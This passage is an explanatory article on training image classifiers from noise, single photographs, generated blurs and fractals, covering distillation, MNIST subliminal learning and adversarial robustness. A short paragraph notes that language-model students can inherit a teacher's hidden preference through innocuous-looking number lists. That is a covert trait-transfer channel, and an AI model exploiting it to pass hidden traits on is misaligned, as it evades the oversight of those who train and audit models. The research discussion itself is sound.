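Noise did far worse than any photograph, but 69.30% is still high for a network that had never seen a picture of anything. On ImageNet, the student trained on noise had an accuracy of 0.1% after 30 epochs, the same as guessing, while an identical student trained on the city picture had reached 52.2%. This may be because the teacher gives similar answers for every noise image. The digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, never classified noise as an 8, and a teacher with a thousand classes may never assign noise to most of them.

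Asano and Saeed also report that patches from the city picture trained a better ImageNet classifier than patches from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but the two students had different teachers. The city student learned from a ResNet-18 and reached 56.8% after 50 epochs, while the student with 1,000 photographs learned from a ResNet-50 and reached 50.9%. With the ResNet-50 as teacher for both, the city picture gave only 45.6%. The difference in teachers therefore explains the city picture's higher score, because the ResNet-18, though the weaker network, was the better teacher.

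The teacher's probabilities matter as well as the images. When the teacher supplied only its most probable class, the wider ImageNet student fell from 69.0% to 43.8%. This fits the linear example, in which the weights could be recovered from the exact probabilities but not from the classes alone.

Asano and Saeed also plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 student in two dimensions. The training patches lay close together in the middle, with the real test photographs in clusters around them. Dai and colleagues' theorem requires a similar arrangement, with real images on the outside and generated ones between them. Such plots distort distances, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

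### Learning digits from noise

Asano and Saeed's students copied the outputs that stand for the classes. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported something odder, which they called subliminal learning. A student can learn to recognise digits by copying outputs that stand for nothing, on images of noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment as follows:

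1. Create a small network with random weights and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare ones.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, on MNIST, with a loss on the ten digit outputs only. The spare outputs change too, because they use the same hidden layers.
3. Show another copy of the untrained network, the student, 60,000 images of uniform noise, and train it to match the teacher's three spare outputs.
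4. Test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

The student was trained without any digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55.28% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50%, which is consistent with this replication.

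Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, varied the conditions in a network with one hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, but no training | 8.37% |
| Only the layer that computes the spare outputs can change | 8.37% |
| Only the layers before it can change | 73.11% |

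The loss on the spare outputs doesn't change the weights that turn hidden features into digit scores, so in the student these weights keep their random starting values. The student's knowledge of digits is therefore in its hidden layer. The teacher's hidden layer was trained alongside digit weights that started at the same values. A student with different starting weights maps hidden features to digit scores in an unrelated way, so imitating the teacher doesn't help it.

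Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain the effect, for a teacher that has taken one small training step. Call that step Δ, a list of the changes to all the weights. For a given noise image, let J hold the rates at which the spare outputs change with each weight. The teacher's spare outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, one training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is

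ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, whatever image it trains on. Since Δ was a step that lowered the loss on digits, a small enough step by the student also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

Suppose the networks have two weights and one spare output, Δ is (1, 2), and a noise image has J = (3, −1). Then JΔ is 1 and the student moves in the direction (3, −1). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the step with Δ is 3 − 2 = 1, so the step is still slightly in the teacher's direction. If the student had started from other weights, the gap between the two networks would come mostly from their different starting points, which have nothing to do with digits.

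The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes many, about 300 for the student in this experiment. Kitkana and Arora measured how well the student's steps agreed with those that would lower the digit loss. The agreement was positive on 78.1% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed the helpful part from every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, yet it matched the teacher's spare outputs on noise just as closely as before. Matching those outputs is therefore not enough to learn to read digits. The student learns this from the route its weights take from the shared starting point.

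Li and colleagues extend the theory to many steps by splitting each step into one part that always helps and others that they assume average out. The split depends on the network behaving almost linearly. Their account still explains why the number of spare outputs matters, since one output passes on only one number per image. Accuracy rose steeply with more outputs, then levelled off at between five and ten.

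Noise was also better than real digits for this kind of copying, the reverse of Asano and Saeed's result. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise varying in every direction and so exercising more of the hidden layer. Digits with shuffled pixels and images of a constant value did worse than real digits, which supports their explanation. Both are also off the manifold, so being off it isn't itself an advantage.

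The effect is best known from language models, where a student can pick up a teacher's preference, such as a fondness for cats, from lists of numbers the teacher generated. The rule about shared weights may be less strict there, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the teacher answered a wide enough range of queries. The explanation may also differ between the two settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a fixed vector that the student learns to add to its internal values. That mechanism can't explain the MNIST result, because training only the constants added in each layer of the digit network left the student close to 10% accuracy.

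Subliminal learning is of little practical use for building a better image classifier. It needs the teacher's starting weights, and anyone who has those and the teacher could simply use the teacher. It is interesting because it proves that a network's responses to noise can contain real information that is useless to nearly every other network.

### Random images and robust accuracy

A student can also gain an ability its teacher lacks. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) added synthetic images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. That classifier was 95.68% accurate on unaltered test photographs, but classifiers trained without adversarial examples usually fail on almost every attacked photograph.

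To make their crudest images, Gowal and colleagues reduced the 5,000 training photographs in each class to 200 coordinates, each measuring how much of a typical pattern of variation a photograph contains. They then drew new coordinates at random from a multidimensional bell curve with the same mean and covariance, and turned them back into pixels. They made a million images this way, 100,000 per class. The results are coloured blurs, and nearly all of them are far from photographs. Measured by the features of a separate network, a blur's nearest neighbour was another blur 99.65% of the time.

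They then compared the blurs with images from four trained generators. They measured robust accuracy under a strong set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. A lower FID means the images are closer to real ones.

| Extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.44% |
| Blurs drawn from the bell curves | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, an autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
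| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The unrealistic blurs added 0.93 points. That gain is less certain than it looks, because it comes from the best of several mixing ratios, and the standard deviation across ten networks trained without extra images was 0.39 points. But the blurs helped at every ratio between 50% and 90% real photographs, which a lucky run would not explain. The realistic diffusion images added 6.29 points, almost seven times as much.

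Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which a network of unlimited size would learn as much from generated images as from an endless supply of real ones:

- the labelling classifier is right about every realistic image;
- the generator never produces an image that is adversarial to that classifier;
- any realistic image has some chance of turning up.

Random sampling nearly always meets the second condition, because adversarial examples are hard to hit by accident. The blurs don't strictly meet the third, because images built from 200 coordinates can't reproduce most photographs exactly, however many the program draws. The conditions give a reason to expect some benefit, but they don't explain the 0.93 points. An earlier paper on the subject, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), has the heading "Randomness is Enough". Gowal and colleagues call their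 discussion "Randomness might be enough", and their results favour this more cautious wording.

A network of limited size needs to use its capacity on images that resemble the test photographs. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the real data and trained networks on 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, the largest network was 17.37 points more robust than the smallest. The largest network had enough capacity to learn from the few relevant images despite the blurs. This result supports the capacity argument for discarding such images.

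The labels don't need to be very accurate. Training with diffusion images labelled by a classifier with 74.47% accuracy gave 58.15% robust accuracy, 2.58 points below the result with labels from the better classifier.

These images add no information about what dogs or ships look like, because the generator and the labelling classifier both learned from the same 50,000 photographs. But the student does more than copy that classifier, because it also learned from adversarial training that a small change to an image leaves its class the same. The researchers supplied that rule, and the extra images gave the student more examples to learn it from.

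Robust accuracy rose to 66.10% with 100 million diffusion images and a larger network, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier network trained without outside data. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where five million generated images raised a large network's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% and made almost no difference to a ResNet-50.

These figures are from 2021. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 had 71.07% robust accuracy, and they treat adding diffusion images as an established way to improve adversarial training. The 2025 work on robust training with less computing, mentioned earlier, also uses generated images but concentrates them near the classifier's boundary. So researchers still add realistic images and now focus on which ones to add rather than whether to add them, while the blurs seem to have remained a demonstration.

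### Labels from a program

Fractal images don't need a network or a person to label them. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021), by Kataoka and colleagues, uses them for pretraining, which means training a network on one task before training it further on the task that matters.

Each class of fractal has its own small set of rules for moving a point. To draw one, the program applies a randomly chosen rule, marks where the point lands, and repeats. Suppose a set has three rules, which move the point halfway to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). From (0.8, 0.4), the first rule leads to (0.4, 0.2) and the second then leads to (0.7, 0.1). After thousands of moves, the marks form a triangle full of triangular holes. Another set of rules produces another shape, and each image's label is the number of the set that produced it. Varying and rotating the shapes gives many images per class.

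According to *Scaling Backwards* (2024), the full collection has 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. Networks pretrained on it perform about as well on some later tasks as networks pretrained on ImageNet or Places365, a large collection of scenes. A set of 1,000 fractal images works at least as well as the full collection.

These labels contain information that no network had, but only about fractals. To tell fractals apart, a network needs to detect edges, curves and repeated shapes, which are also useful for classifying photographs. Asano and Saeed note that earlier work had already shown that networks can learn basic features such as edges and colour contrasts from few real images or none. The network still has to learn the names of the classes from labelled photographs in the second stage of training. The fair comparison is therefore between fractals and photographs as starting points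 for the same later task, and "some later tasks" means that photographs may be the better start for others.

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), by Baradad and colleagues, uses structured noise instead of fractals, including pictures from an untrained image generator with random weights. The generator's layers still give neighbouring pixels related colours, unlike plain static. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) looks for an image property that predicts which kinds of noise are good for pretraining.

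Images that are good for pretraining aren't necessarily good for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. Asano and Saeed tried distilling on CIFAR-10 with about 50,000 fractals and with about 50,000 pictures from an untrained generator. Patches from one photograph gave better students than either. They also found that crowded, detailed pictures were the best sources for distillation, which wasn't the case in an earlier study that used single pictures for pretraining without labels. This makes sense if a teacher's outputs are most informative on pictures that contain something like its classes, while pretraining needs only enough structure to learn from.

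Noise with random labels is the extreme case, because nothing connects the images to the labels. A network can only memorise the pairs, and what it memorises can't help it recognise a photograph. Training on them could help only if later training on photographs is faster or produces a better classifier when it starts from the resulting weights instead of the usual random ones.
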